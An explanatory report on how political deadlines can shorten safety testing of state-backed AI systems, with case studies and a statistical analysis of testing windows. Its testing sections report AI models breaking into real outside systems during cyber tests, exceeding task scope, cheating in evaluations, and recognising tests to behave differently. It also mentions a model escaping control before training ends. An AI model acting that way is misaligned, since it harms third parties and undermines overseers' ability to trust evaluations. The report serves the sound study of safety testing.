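# Politically timed AI milestones and shortened safety testing in state-run AGI projects

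## State AI projects, political dates and safety testing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A state AGI effort is a project to build AGI that a government runs or directs. The government may want to announce or release its system by a political date, meaning an election, a summit, a national anniversary or another day that officials choose for its political meaning, regardless of technical readiness. Safety testers need time with a nearly finished model, and depending on what they find, they may need more time than the date allows.

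Definitions of AGI differ, so a government that has promised AGI by a certain day could keep its promise by choosing a definition that its system meets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other authors require AGI to outperform people at every task. Similar definitions can lead to very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey that the study cites, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but full automation of labour only in 2116.

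### What governments have proposed, and what they run

The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, dated November 19, 2024, recommended first that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to obtain AGI. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to report on the security side of economic relations with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. It defined AGI strictly, as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

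The recommendation singled out two measures. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority grade in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Neither measure concerns safety testing. The recommendation has no completion date, although a race creates time pressure whenever the rival seems close.

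Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast something similar five months earlier. In *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought literal nationalisation was possible but unlikely. He expected something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture in which the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He argued that private companies could not protect AGI from foreign spies and should not command it. He also imagined a dilemma that a fixed date would make harder, in which safety measurements look ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports suggest that China is racing ahead. He was not confident that a government would handle this competently, but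 he thought startups would do worse.

The commission's critics disagreed with one another about the remedy. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called an AGI race a "suicide race" because competitors would have no opportunity to work out how to control what they built. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted a national programme but wanted it to be open and civilian, like the Apollo moon landings, because secrecy would reduce public trust. Openness would let more people examine the testing, but it would not remove the political deadline, since Apollo itself had to meet President Kennedy's promise of a landing before the end of the 1960s.

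As far as anyone outside classified programmes can tell, no government now trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, itself. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes nearly all top-ranked models to American and Chinese companies. It counts 21 state-backed projects that had trained a model from scratch by June 2026, all of them below the frontier. One of the larger is South Korea's A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom trained for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, with government grants and the company's own hardware. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists others, including Singapore's SEA-LION, Switzerland's Apertus and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reported that Falcon H1 ranked above models from India,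 South Korea and elsewhere in an index of "sovereign" models, but the index measured such things as government ownership and depth in the local language.

The U.S. government mostly buys and adapts companies' AI models. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission builds its scientific agents on American companies' frontier models, according to the department's *Genesis Mission Models Team*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 as a task force for coordination and outreach. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

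The words "run or directed" in the definition leave it unclear whether AI projects in the United States and China qualify. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judges the United States "not close to formal nationalization" and describes China as steering its laboratories through model registration, allocation of computing power and partnerships with state firms, without seizing them. It argues that the test should be who may decide to release, delay or restrict a model, not who owns the laboratory. By that test, a company could become part of a state AGI effort without a change of ownership.

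No one has yet observed a political deadline putting pressure on a government's own AGI tests. In the nearest cases, state-backed AI launches have had political sponsors but much weaker models, while companies have more capable models but work to commercial deadlines. Government programmes in nuclear power, medicine and missile defence have combined political deadlines with formal safety reviews, but their testers had a far better idea of what to look for.

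### From capability tests to a decision

Pre-deployment risk assessment means the tests, analysis and decision that should come before anyone puts a model to use. Developers and governments organise this work differently, but the steps have a natural order.

Safety testing begins with capability tests, which check whether a model can do things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or without supervision, such as breaking into a computer network, guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or carrying out AI research alone. A model often fails at a task on the first try but succeeds once someone rewrites the instructions, supplies software tools or trains it a little further. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and a test with too little of it understates the danger.

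Next, or at the same time, testers try to break the safeguards. A model that can write an attack program may have learned to refuse the request, and filters may watch its output. Testers try to get past both, usually with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick the model into complying. This step can matter a great deal. According to The Cairo Review, US officials temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 because they believed they had learned of a jailbreak, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited.

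Evaluators then analyse the results. They read through records of what the model did, check whether each failure came from the model or from a broken test, ask whether the model recognised the test and behaved differently as a result, and compare what remains with the developer's thresholds for concern. This comparison works only if the thresholds exist, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how the United States might run such a project, found that companies' thresholds were often vague. At the time only xAI had named the tests it would use, and it had not settled which scores would trigger a response. Vague thresholds make it easier to meet a fixed date, because almost any result can pass.

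The developer uses the analysis to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A case that covers two hundred vetted staff on a closed network does not cover a release to the public, so a late change of plan can leave the developer with a sound case that does not apply to the new use.

The last step is to decide whether to release the system, release it with restrictions, wait or stop. This decision is a release gate if the rules forbid release until a named body has approved it or the system has met a stated test. An override is any release of a system that has not passed the gate, whether or not the law allows it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends gates throughout development, each requiring a safety case before the project moves on, and a board with legal power to refuse.

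The testing window is the time evaluators have between receiving a near-final model and the release decision. Politics can set its length directly. Trump's executive order of June 2026 invited companies to let the government test their most advanced models for 30 days before release. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that David Sacks, until recently the president's AI adviser, had secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary. If the model arrives late and the release date doesn't move, the time lost comes mainly from the later steps, the analysis and the safety case.

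External evaluators, who work outside the organisation that built a model, do some of the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do this for governments, and METR, a research group, does it independently. In a state AGI project, a government institute would still be outside the project, but it would answer to the same government that had chosen the milestone date.

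### Five milestones

A milestone is the event that a government ties to a political date. Five kinds are worth separating, because testers need to know much more before some than before others.

When a leader announces that an AI system exists or soon will, the announcement can alarm rivals into hurrying and tie the government's credibility to a schedule, even though it gives nobody access to the system. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit software flaws. The news alarmed Washington and helped turn the White House towards safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). If a government retracts an announcement, that doesn't undo what other governments have already done in response.

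A demonstration shows an audience the system performing tasks that the organisers choose and probably rehearse. If the system runs on an isolated machine, the main risk is that viewers see its best run and wrongly conclude that it is ready. If it is connected to a live network, its mistakes can have real consequences. The organisers can end the session at any moment, but people tend to keep expecting a prompt release afterwards.

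Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, is less visible than public release and can be more dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a spy could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), that its developers could misuse it, and that a sufficiently powerful model could escape control even before training ends. A government could easily overlook this milestone because nothing has been released. Staff can switch the model off if no copy has left the organisation, but they will find it harder to trace and remove the code it has written or its influence on the next model.

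With limited access, chosen outsiders use the system while the developer keeps the weights. The group can be small, like the technology companies and maintainers of critical software who first received access to Mythos, or very large. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on a roll-out of special versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The added risks are that an approved user misuses the system or that someone steals an approved user's account. The developer can withdraw access quickly. *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that by late June 2026 Anthropic had shut off certain models altogether because it could not reliably enforce a restriction on foreign nationals. The shutdown did not undo anything users had already done with the models.

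General release opens the system to everyone, but the risk depends on how people get access. If they use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can still repair its safeguards, watch for abuse or shut it down. If they can download the weights, nobody can do any of this, because copies can't be recalled and a user with modest skill can train the refusals away. Governments still have reasons to like open weights, since a country that holds them can run and adapt a model without a foreign company's permission. South Korea released A.X K1 this way, under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. The risk may be small for a model of that strength, but releasing the weights of an AGI would be the one milestone that couldn't be reversed if a problem were found later.

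### Elections, summits and anniversaries

Political dates put different kinds of pressure on a schedule, depending on how early people know them, who can move them and whose approval the government wants.

| Political date | How far ahead people know it | Who can move it | Who is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Years, where the law fixes it; sometimes only weeks, where a leader can call one | The legislature, or the leader who calls it | Voters, opposition parties, the domestic press |
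| Summit | Usually months | The host and guests, by agreement | Foreign governments, investors |
| National anniversary | Decades | Nobody | Citizens and, in a one-party state, the party's own ranks |

An election leaves less room for delay than any other political date, because a system released even a day after the vote can't help the government win it. But a visible accident would also do the government the most damage just before polling day, so a nervous incumbent might hold a release back. Whether the government rushes or delays the release probably depends on how likely the public is to notice a fault before the vote.

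Summits are more flexible because leaders can sign a statement about a system that nobody has finished testing, which commits them to less than a release would. When the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, a dialogue on governing frontier models was under consideration, largely because of Mythos, according to The Cairo Review. The danger at a summit is that a modest announcement looks weak in front of a rival.

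An anniversary such as July 4, 2026, the 250th of American independence, is known far in advance, so planners can count back from it and reserve months for testing. But if development overruns, the date cannot move, and planners come under pressure to shorten something else. Testing is easier to shorten than a training run, and the assessment may be incomplete when the date arrives.

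## How a political date gets attached to an AI milestone

The date for an AI milestone usually becomes fixed over months, and it is easy to change in the early stages.

The process begins when a leader, or someone speaking for one, says that a system will be ready for an occasion. The wording is usually vague ("by early next year"), and no plans depend on it yet. Officials then write the date into an order, a grant or a contract, as the US government did with the reactors it wanted by July 4, 2026. After that, a delay means someone has to ask a superior for more time or explain in a report why the work is late.

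The date becomes harder to move once organisers have booked a hall, invited ministers and encouraged partner companies to time their own news to the event, because a delay then also disrupts people outside the project. Officials' reputations begin to depend on the date too. A director who has told legislators that a system is nearly ready will have to face them again, often when asking for money. By this point, moving the date is a public failure. Cutting testing is easier, because journalists can see that a launch is late but not that a test was skipped.

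Organisers can also keep the date and change the event, by announcing a system instead of releasing it or by showing a film instead of a live demonstration. Something like this happened in both cases below. Neither involved AGI, so they are better evidence of how political dates get attached to milestones than of what a rushed release of a dangerous system would look like.

### India's models and the AI Impact Summit

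The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme that gives Indian developers computing power and other support. In 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, to build the country's first "sovereign" large language model, meaning one that India would not have to rent from a foreign company. On November 19 of that year, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan told a reporter that the company was "trying to get the model out by February". Das wrote in *Sarvam likely to unveil India's maiden sovereign AI model by February* that the launch would probably come before or during the India AI Impact Summit, and described the summit as the government's flagship event for showing India's AI capabilities, particularly sovereign models. In the same article, an IT ministry official acknowledged that India was behind the United States and China, and short of computing power, data and capital.

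Raghavan's statement was still tentative, but the summit had fixed dates. It ran from February 16 to 21, 2026, and drew delegations from more than 80 countries, about 20 heads of state and some 300,000 participants, according to Rai (2026) in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India, called the display of home-grown models a "particularly symbolic" part of the summit. He took it as a sign that India wanted to create foundational AI and not only supply IT services. A model that was a month late would have missed that audience. BharatGen, another state-backed project, was working to the same week. It unveiled a 17-billion-parameter model at the summit, and its lead researcher met Prime Minister Narendra Modi at the accompanying exhibition, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026).

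Sarvam met the date, launching two models on February 18 with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (individual weights). In November the plan had been for a single model with 120 billion, though the summit may not have been a reason for the change. The company showed benchmark results in which the smaller model beat several well-known systems. It also demonstrated a chatbot called Vikram talking in Hindi and Punjabi, including one conversation on a basic keypad phone. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*, reported that both models "will be released as open source", so outsiders could not yet examine the weights.

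Sarvam released the weights on March 6, 16 days after the unveiling. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reported that anyone could download them from AIKosh, the Indian government's AI repository, or from Hugging Face, under a licence that permits commercial use and modification. Both models were already running in Sarvam's own products.

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the post that accompanied the models' weights, describes the company's safety work. The company assembled a dataset of risky requests, some of them specific to India, and added jailbreak prompts found through automated red-teaming, in which software searches for ways to make a model misbehave. Engineers paired the prompts with safe answers and trained the models on them. This should make the models safer, but it doesn't measure how safe they are. The post has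 long tables of scores for mathematics, coding, general knowledge and web search. No safety scores turned up for either model, from the company or anyone else, though some may exist. The lack of scores matters more because the models are built to serve all 22 of India's scheduled languages, and most public safety tests concentrate on English and a few other widely used languages.

On April 2, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the larger model at 18 and the smaller at 12 on its Intelligence Index. The firm's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) compared these scores with 8 for an earlier model that Sarvam had built on top of a French one. The index measures capability, not whether the safeguards work.

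The summit date fixed the unveiling but not the release of the weights, which came 16 days later. That is a fairly benign result, because publishing weights can't be undone. Sarvam may have used the 16 days for some further testing, but it had already promised open weights in front of a large international audience. If a late test of a much stronger model had found something alarming, its developer would have had to withdraw that promise within weeks of the summit, and the government would have had to explain why its showpiece was staying private.

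### The Genesis Mission's 270 days

In the United States, President Trump set the dates in the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to apply AI to science, on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency. It gives the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national science challenges, 90 to identify computing resources, and 120 to choose the first datasets and models. It also directs the secretary to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of a shared AI and computing platform on at least one of the challenges within 270 days.

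The 270-day deadline fell on August 21, 2026. The order does not explain why it set 270 days. It required the secretary only to try to hold a demonstration by then, as far as available money allowed, so a late or partial demonstration would not have violated the order.

The order treats risk mostly as a matter of security, covering classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of users. It sets a deadline for the demonstration but sets aside no time for testing how the AI agents behave, and it does not make the demonstration depend on such a test.

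The people running the programme also added urgency. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told a House committee that the one way he could see the mission failing was "that we don't move fast enough", according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Gil also promised a great deal of work on protecting the mission's models, but said that success would depend on the country's ability to "execute and run faster". FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reported that early in 2026 the department had a deadline for its demonstration but hadn't settled the format. Gil said that teams were already using AI to attack their own systems and improve the defences, so the programme included some adversarial testing, aimed at least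 in part at intruders.

By July, FedScoop described the timelines as tight and the pressure as high. In an interview in FedScoop's *Energy Department’s CIO office is here to ‘feed’ the Genesis Mission team* (2026), Conner Prochaska, the department's chief AI officer, said that its policies and rules, some of them decades old, "don't bend" for the sake of speed. That is some evidence that deadlines don't simply override procedure. But the decades-old rules can't have been written with AI agents in mind, and a deadline can lead staff to skip tests that no rule requires, even if every existing rule stays in place.

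The department held its first Genesis Mission Summit in Washington on July 22, day 240 of the 270, and gathered other news for the occasion. That day it announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners and the first research awards, which went to 278 teams (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The centrepiece, a demonstration of the platform, was a pre-recorded video shown just before lunch after several delays and false starts. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported applause before and after, though some in the audience were disappointed not to see the platform working live.

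In the video, a researcher could pick a commercial AI model through a "Model Access Gateway", generate a key and start work without waiting for procurement. The platform would also offer simulation agents and datasets from the national laboratories, and users could connect their own tools. Much of the recent engineering had gone into a single sign-on that lets people from different institutions use one identity. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience that they had "a platform with a capital 'P' here today". Johney Green, who directs the Savannah River National Laboratory, looked forward to using it "as it emerges". The order had asked for the platform to work on a science challenge, but FedScoop's report doesn't identify one that it had worked on.

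According to American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, user documentation written some time after the summit, access is limited to first-phase award teams that have filled in a questionnaire and been approved. These teams get a chat interface with a basic agent builder, and can call the models from their own programs. Agentic workflows, data discovery and model evaluations are "planned but not yet active". The evaluations are probably tools for comparing how well models do scientific work, so their absence is weak evidence about safety testing. The missing agentic workflows matter more for judging the demonstration, since such workflows were a large part of the platform's appeal.

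Elsewhere, the U.S. Department of Energy warns its award teams that a reusable agent isn't ready merely because it has completed a demonstration. The agent should also have an owner, documented permissions, evidence from evaluation and known limitations. The department's public page *The Genesis Mission Platform* calls the platform "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built".

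Nothing public shows that the summit cut short any safety test of the platform. The department kept its date by showing a film and then letting in small, approved groups, a cautious way to meet a deadline. But the case shows why officials cared about being seen to deliver. Four months later Gil was asking Congress for more money, partly by giving lawmakers demonstrations. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers had rejected the White House's request to set aside $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft capped Genesis work across three other offices at about $468 million. Gil called the mission "a decade-long endeavor", but Congress decides its budget year by year, so the programme needs something to show well before then.

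### Why an official may prefer the date

An official can read the safety evidence correctly and still choose the date. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

A government plans to release a system on a certain day. If it does, there is a 6% chance that the system has a serious flaw, which would do 100 units of harm. Another 20 days of testing would cut the chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm to the public from 6 units to 2.

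The official who decides doesn't bear all of that harm. Suppose they bear a fifth of it, through damage to their career or reputation. Waiting is then worth a fifth of 4, or 0.8, to them. If hitting the date is worth 2 to them, in praise, promotion or next year's budget, they release the system. An official who bore all the harm would compare 4 with 2 and wait. Releasing and waiting are equally good for an official who bears exactly half.

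Each step in fixing a date raises the value of meeting it. Soon after the first loose statement, keeping to the date might be worth only 0.5 to the same official, who would then accept 20 more days of testing because the testing is worth 0.8. Once the order is public and the guests have accepted, keeping to the date is worth 2, so the official releases on schedule even though the flaw is just as likely and the test just as useful. A safety team that wants more time should therefore ask before the invitations go out, although it will usually have less evidence at that stage.

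The official may bear less of the harm for several reasons. They may have left office by the time the flaw appears, or so many people may have signed the approval that nobody is blamed. A state AGI project would probably be very secretive, which would shield the official too. Much of the harm could also fall on people in other countries, who can't vote the official out.

The example leaves out some things that would make the official look better. Many officials care about the public for its own sake, and some would lose far more than a fifth if they had signed a statement that the system was safe. Meeting the date may also benefit the public. If a rival state were close behind, an earlier release might be worth more than 4 units to everyone, and releasing would then be the right decision. The official also wouldn't know the percentages, and neither would anyone else involved. If the official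 believed that the extra testing would cut the risk only from 3% to 2%, waiting would save just one unit, and even someone who bore all the harm would release. Optimism about the system can do as much damage as a selfish motive, and it is harder to spot.

### When an election delays a launch

The same illustration can show when fear of blame would make a government delay a launch until after a vote. Suppose a serious fault would do the official 80 units of harm if voters saw it before polling day, and 20 if it appeared afterwards. If any fault were certain to show before the vote, waiting would be worth 4% of 80, or 3.2, which is more than the 2 for hitting the date, so the official would wait. If only one fault in four would show in time, the average harm would fall to 35 units and waiting would be worth 1.4, so the official would release. The election makes a leader much more careful about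 quick, visible failures, such as a chatbot insulting a minority or giving out the wrong polling place, than about a flaw that takes a year to surface.

A commercial example is Sora, OpenAI's model for making video from written descriptions, which the company previewed in February 2024. In March, Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI would not release anything unless it was confident about the effects on elections around the world. OpenAI released Sora to subscribers on December 9, about five weeks after the US presidential election. The timing is consistent with a delay for the election but doesn't prove there was one. In October, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, had attributed the wait to the need to improve the model, deal with safety problems such as impersonation, and find enough computing power.

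The OpenAI case applies only partly to governments. OpenAI worried that people would use its product to mislead voters, but it was not running for office. A government would share that worry and also fear that voters would punish it for a failure. Fear of blame is a poor substitute for a testing requirement, because it holds back what the public can see. A government might postpone a general release until after the vote while its own staff kept using the system and outsiders believed the project was waiting. The delay improves safety only if testers spend the time testing.

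### Which dates push hardest

Elections create the strongest incentives in both directions, and the riskiest case is probably an impressive system whose faults are slow to appear. The period after a defeat could also be risky, because an outgoing team may want a legacy and will be out of office when the consequences arrive.

At a summit, the praise comes from foreign leaders and investors, who go home at the end of the week and are unlikely to notice a fault that emerges months later, so the official bears little of the harm. But a live failure in front of 20 heads of state would be humiliating, which gives the host a reason to lower the risk on the day by rehearsing, filming the demonstration in advance, or announcing something instead of releasing it.

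Most anniversaries put less pressure on a project because another comes the next year. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet for the mission's first anniversary on November 24, 2026, lists 297 research projects, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, and a new supercomputer that the department brought online in under a year. An agency can mark such an anniversary with whatever it has already finished. A 250th anniversary or a centenary comes only once, so the pressure is greater, particularly in a one-party state, where an official's career depends on superiors who are all watching the same day. There may also be no opposition or free press to expose a fault afterwards, so officials there have more to gain from meeting the date, and less to fear from a flaw, than in any of the other cases.

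## How long frontier AI testing takes and what a shorter window misses

An official deciding whether to move a date needs to know what the extra days of testing would add. That depends on how evaluators spend their time, because some tasks take about as long in a short assessment as in a long one.

### How evaluators spend the time

Before testing, external evaluators need accounts, secure machines, an agreement about who may see what, and a sealed environment where the model can attempt dangerous tasks without affecting real systems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that arranging these safeguards also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who may never have done it before.

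Mistakes in test set-up can be serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Nothing suggests that haste caused the mistake, but a hurried team is less likely to catch one like it.

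Next, evaluators adapt their tests. A test that challenged last year's model may be too easy for this year's, and a near-perfect score can't show how much more the model could do. Models had reached this ceiling on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's own report for security specialists. Harder tests take longer to write and run. METR (2026) describes the MirrorCode benchmark, in which an AI agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

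Elicitation has no natural end because evaluators can always try another prompt, tool or round of training. They stop when time runs out or when further attempts no longer raise the score, and they learn much about the model's limits only in the second case. Deeper access can save some time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators need fewer samples for a reliable estimate when they can see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word.

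Evaluators also have to repeat tests, because the same model can behave differently on each attempt. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards were off, so this isn't the rate for the released product. But if the chance was about 21% per run, a tester would have missed the behaviour about four times in five with one run and about one time in ten with ten runs.

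Planners most easily forget the work of interpreting test results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, partly to check whether it was underperforming on purpose. The review found many cases of the model cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether anything could make the measurements misleading.

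Automated reading is much faster, but it can miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic wanted to quickly disclose any break-ins by its models, so it had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. The agents found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to a second stage of review, and found nothing else of similar severity.

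If evaluators find a fault, the developer repairs the model or its filters, and the evaluators check that the repair works and hasn't caused a new problem. Earlier test results apply only partly to the repaired version. If evaluators find a fault on the last day, the developer has to choose between releasing an unchecked repair and missing the deadline.

### How much time evaluators get

The clearest official figure is the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as an appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, except that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less for Sonnet 4.5.

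One analysis, based on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, concludes that one to three weeks of testing often finds only the obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators can try basic prompts, attack the safeguards with known methods and run public benchmarks. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build special tools for the model or rerun tests that failed. The conclusion would be more secure if two equally skilled teams had tested the same model, one for a week and the other for four, and compared what they found. AI also has nothing like the decades of records on medicines that regulators approved close to a deadline.

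In 2026 the figures became harder to compare because evaluators increasingly assessed whole companies instead of single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had an assessment window of February 16 to March 16. This is 21 weekdays, almost exactly the EU figure, but spread over four companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. METR published its first assessment using this access three weeks later. The 30 days in Trump's June 2026 order are about 21 working days, if the order means calendar days.

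Some people want a legal minimum for testing time. In November 2026, annawang (2026) proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that developers wait at least 10 calendar days, possibly rising to 90, before using a new model internally for anything but safety testing. The wait might need to grow because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or many cooperating agents, are hard to elicit quickly.

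Most published figures for testing time don't show how long people had to think about the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. Developers who follow it report how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and any notable disagreements over what the results meant. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer that allowed one afternoon could meet the first requirement by disclosing it, but outsiders would then know how short the period was.

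### Why half the time gives less than half the evidence

Suppose set-up and interpretation together take 12 working days, however long the window is. Evaluators then have 8 days to run tests in a 20-day window, and none if the window is halved to 10 days.

Teams with only 10 days reuse an old set-up, skip the adaptation and read fewer transcripts, which is presumably how evaluators produced results on the Claude models in a week. Extra staff can also do some of the work in parallel. The 12 days can therefore shrink, but the evaluators then know less about whether the tests worked and what the results mean.

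A standard piece of statistics shows how much the lost testing days matter. Suppose a model has some unknown chance, p, of failing in a dangerous way each time someone uses it. Evaluators run n independent trials and see no failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so the evaluators can rule out any value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

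(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is nearly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. This is a 95% confidence upper bound, so the true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero.

At 500 trials a day, five days of testing give 2,500 trials and an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate. Twenty days give 10,000 trials and a bound of 0.03%. If people use the released system a million times a day, the evaluators can't rule out up to 1,200 failures a day after five days of testing, or up to 300 after twenty. The table combines these figures with the 12 days of fixed work.

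| Testing window (working days) | Days left for trials | Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day that remain possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 20 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.075% | 750 |
| 17 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| 14 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 12 or fewer | 0 | 0 | none | no limit |

Cutting three days from a 20-day testing window shortens it by 15% but raises the number of failures that evaluators can't rule out by 60%. Cutting another three days more than doubles that higher number. An official who agrees to cut only a few days may be giving up most of the evidence.

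The bounds in the table apply only if no trial fails. If evaluators see one failure in 4,000 trials, the bound rises from 0.075% to about 0.12%. In practice they would also want the fault repaired, and would then repeat most of the trials.

The figure of 500 trials a day is also an assumption, and it is low for short automated tests. A government with plenty of chips could run 10,000 brief trials in an afternoon, and the difference between five days and twenty would then no longer affect the calculation. But running more copies in parallel doesn't shorten a task that takes an agent three days, and human experts who probe for weaknesses can't work much faster either. As models take on longer tasks, more of the testing will probably be this slow.

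### What the calculation leaves out

The rule of three applies only to situations like those in the trials. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind nobody tested, perhaps in a language none of the evaluators spoke. At a million uses a day, the clean trials put no limit on how many of those 10,000 uses fail. This could easily matter more than the difference between 300 and 1,200. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for untested cases and tell one another what works. More time helps here only if evaluators spend it on new kinds of test, since repeating the old ones tightens the bound only for situations already covered.

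Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's researchers have looked inside their models for signs of this during simulated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), who reported these figures in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company gave little indication of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, even 10,000 clean trials may be poor evidence of how it behaves outside tests. A longer window gives evaluators time to build more realistic tests, but they may not succeed.

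The model can change while evaluators are testing it. Charnock and colleagues count this as a drawback of the 20-day window, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, and the version tested may differ too much from the one released. A state project with a fixed date would have to either freeze the model early and unveil a weaker system than it could have had, or keep improving the model and accept that part of the assessment covers an outdated version. Under annawang's proposal, developers would file a digital fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor before the waiting period started, so that everyone could confirm which version the evaluators had tested.

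### How OpenAI shortened its tests

The best-known accounts of hurried testing concern OpenAI, which released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

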